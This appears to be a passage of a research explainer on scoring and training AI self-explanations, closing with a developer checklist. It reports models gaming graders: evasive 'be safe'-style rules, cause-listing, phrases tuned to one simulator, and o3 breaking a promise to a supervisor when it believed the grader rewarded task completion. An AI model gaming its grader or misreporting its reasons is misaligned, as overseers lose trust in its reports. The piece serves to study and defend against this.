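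Hase and Potts describe how their own method could increase the influence of hints on a model's answers. They gave extra weight to reasoning that corrected a simulator's mistake. Simulators that saw only the answer rarely guessed that a hint had changed it, so most of their mistakes occurred when the model had followed one. Rewarding those cases reinforced both following the hint and admitting its influence. A weight of five kept the influence of hints roughly constant in large enough models, but a higher weight could increase it.

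In two of the experiments without hints, one on everyday ethics and one on law, the gains came from more consistent answers, not from the reasoning. A developer may welcome that, since few people want a chatbot that gives conflicting answers to similar legal questions. But it is a problem if the developer wanted to know how the original model behaved, or takes the higher score as evidence of better explanations.

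Self-CTRL's behaviour training deliberately changes the model to make it follow its stated rules. In the experiment by Pres and colleagues, this raised the accuracy of predictions made without the rules from 73.0% to 78.5%, while the NSG fell from −0.09 to −0.29. Calculated from these figures, accuracy with the rules barely moved, from about 71% to 72%, so the NSG fell mainly because observers could predict the model better without the rules.

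A developer who wants the behaviour to stay the same can test explanations against a saved copy of the original model, or penalise drift. Karvonen and colleagues kept the behaviour almost unchanged by applying their penalty to only 1% of training samples. But a penalty on drift also blocks welcome changes.

Rewarding a model only for how much its explanation improves a simulator's predictions stops it from earning points just by becoming more predictable. But this also gives the model an incentive to behave in unexpected ways and then explain them. Developers therefore need to monitor the behaviour itself, for example by measuring how often hints change the model's answers.

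### Rules that fit any behaviour

A rule such as "be safe" can fit almost any response if a judge sees the response before deciding whether it follows the rule. When Pres and colleagues trained for consistency without safeguards, their models often ended up giving this rule for every kind of request.

Part of the remedy was a jury with conflicting moral views. Four of its eight members were told to judge by a moral theory: utilitarianism, deontology (an ethics of duties), virtue ethics or care ethics. The other four were told to reject one of these theories. Each juror read the rule, the request and the response and judged whether the response followed the rule. The reward was the average of their judgments.

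Suppose a chatbot explains how to pick a lock. Under the rule "be safe", jurors concerned with consequences might approve, because most people who ask are locked out of their own homes. Other jurors might object. If the jury splits evenly, the rule scores 0.5. The rule "I explain how locks work, including how to pick them" would score close to 1 because it leaves jurors little to disagree about.

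The jury didn't catch every evasive rule. One user asked for a company policy that would give an AI assistant ultimate control over which projects to prioritise. After explanation training, the model's rule for requests about AI identity and control was that it would not give instructions for hacking credit card systems or describe suicide methods. The model wrote the policy, and all eight jurors found that its response followed the rule, although they were instructed to reject rules irrelevant to the request. The jurors were all the same small model with different instructions, so they probably missed many of the same problems.

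Such a rule can still help with prediction, because a reader might correctly infer that the model refuses only extreme requests. This may be partly why explanation training raised the NSG so much. But the reader can't learn from the rule how the model handles requests about control.

A more direct remedy is to have the simulator predict the response before seeing it. A rule like "Be safe" then earns little reward, because it doesn't help the simulator predict whether the response will be an answer or a refusal. Pres and colleagues tried asking jurors how likely each response was under the rule, but the probabilities varied too little to be useful for training. The jurors also tended to judge whether a response was good instead of whether the rule predicted it. Larger jurors might do better but would cost more to run.

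### Listing every possible cause

Suppose a chatbot says that its verdict on the business plan depended on the market, the costs, the team, the timing, the user's tone and the user's remark about being proud of the plan, but only the remark mattered. If researchers test the explanation by changing only that remark, it will pass. If they change each of the six factors in turn, a simulator that trusts the explanation will expect the verdict to change every time and be wrong five times. A simulator given an explanation that names only the remark would predict all six results correctly.

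An explanation that lists more guesses can inflate a score that only checks whether the true cause appears. Karvonen and colleagues ran into this problem when they had a judge compare explanations with the causes their experiments had found, because untrained models often wrote longer explanations with more guesses. A better test includes changes that make no difference. Half of the yes-or-no questions the team used for training described such changes. The drawback is that researchers have to run many experiments in which the change has no effect.

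Training can also make explanations longer without anyone asking for it, as it did when Hase and Potts reinforced the model's own successful attempts. The extra words may have been informative, since longer reasoning has more room to mention a real influence. But training on rewritten reasoning gave better results without the extra length, with a score of 81% on new kinds of hint, compared with about 67% for the reinforced model.

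Penalizing each word would discourage long lists, but it would also discourage mentioning rare causes, such as the police exception in the chatbot's refusals.

### Writing for one simulator

If the same simulator scores every explanation, a model could learn phrases that raise its score only with that simulator. Suppose the simulator tends to predict a changed answer when an explanation contains the word "arguably". Training could teach the model to write "arguably" when its answer would change, and the score would rise even though a human reader would learn nothing. No private code like this was reported in the training experiments described here.

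There is better evidence that human and AI simulators read explanations differently. In the 2020 study, three of the researchers acted as simulators for 600 examples. They predicted people's answers better than AI simulators did and models' answers worse, with an average difference of about 13 percentage points. Whether an explanation helped the AI simulator correlated only weakly (0.29) with whether it helped the human one. Hase and colleagues warn that training a model and a simulator together may widen this gap.

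Whether training seems to work can also depend on the simulator. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiments, the trained explanations helped weak simulators but misled strong ones, so a developer who tested only a weak simulator would have seen an improvement. In Hase and Potts's experiments, reinforcing the model's own attempts worked very poorly with most simulators but better with one that reasoned before predicting.

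A developer can train with several simulators and keep another for the final test. A different model could also reword each explanation before the simulator reads it, which would break codes that depend on particular words but might blur real details. Human readers are the best check, but using them is slow. The 600 examples, less than 1% of the data, took 1,800 individual responses.

### Passing the tests with the wrong cause

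An explanation can predict every tested case even if it names something that only accompanies the cause, just as a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. Qwen3-8B's explanation for choosing *Phineas and Ferb* had this weakness.

A model's reasoning can also leave out the fact that determines its answer. In another of Karvonen and colleagues' cases, a user asked Qwen3-8B for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of the 30, its reasoning did not mention how it would portray him. When the researchers replaced Wilson's name with a fictional one, the peace-seeking leader appeared in only 3 of 30 responses. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the request, but someone reading the reasoning would not have known to test the name.

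Rare behaviour is even easier to miss. If a chatbot behaves oddly in one request out of 1,000, a random test of 500 requests has a 61% chance of containing no such case. An explanation that omits the behaviour would then lose no reward. Pres and colleagues did not test their trained rules on requests designed to break them, and they expect their method to miss rare behaviour.

Developers can have an investigator search for changes that contradict each explanation, as CHIVE does. An investigation with Claude Opus costs one to two dollars, so checking 10,000 explanations would cost $10,000 to $20,000. A cheaper model can do the work for less than a tenth of that, though a stronger one may propose more possible causes, and any cause the investigator doesn't propose goes untested.

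### Learning what the grader rewards

A model may explain itself accurately because it has learned that the grader rewards accuracy. Another model may do so whether or not anyone will check. Their explanations would be equally good where the grader can check them, but the two models might differ where it can't.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of difference in coding tasks in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. This is normally hard to measure because graders mostly reward what developers want. Using the prompt to tell the model about a conflict between the two doesn't work well either, because the model may recognise the test.

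The researchers instead trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one experiment, the first copy's documents said the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The second copy's documents said the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

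They used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, siding with the grader also tended to increase during training, even on trivial choices such as single or double quotation marks. In a separate experiment, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, while a version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

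Højmark and colleagues tested models without safety training on a narrow range of tasks, and caution that a model may behave differently elsewhere. They did not study self-explanations or train any model on a simulator's accuracy, so their results don't show that a reward for prediction makes models reward-seeking, or that it does so more than a reward for approval, which also has a grader.

The results give a reason not to assume that accuracy under testing will carry over to questions nobody can check. Suppose a developer asks a model whether it privately suspected it was being tested. A reward-seeking model might give whatever answer it expects a grader to prefer, and its good record on checkable questions wouldn't rule this out. Adding more checkable questions may not help, because a model that correctly anticipates the grader will do well on those too.

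A developer could adapt the experiment to explanations by training one copy of the model to believe that graders prefer explanations that admit outside influence and users prefer ones that don't, and training another copy to believe the reverse. If the first copy's explanations admitted more outside influence than the second's for the same behaviour, the developer would have reason to distrust both. Each comparison would require training two copies, each on about 9,000 documents if the developer followed the original method, and models don't always recall the invented beliefs during a task.

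### A checklist for developers

- Collect each explanation before revealing the changed questions, and use several kinds of change.
- Have the simulator give probabilities before it sees the model's response, and score them with a proper scoring rule.
- Compare the result with what the same simulator predicts without the explanation, and check separately for leakage if it is predicting the answer to the original question.
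- Include plenty of changes that make no difference, so that listing every possible cause lowers the score.
- Decide in advance whether training may change the model's behaviour, and measure that behaviour before and after.
- Train with more than one simulator, keep a strong one for the final test, and try a sample of explanations on people.
- Pay for a search for cases that contradict the explanation, especially rare cases where a mistake would be serious.
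- Keep some kinds of change out of training altogether, and report the results on them separately.
- Test whether explanations shift with the model's beliefs about its grader before relying on them where no experiment can check the answer.
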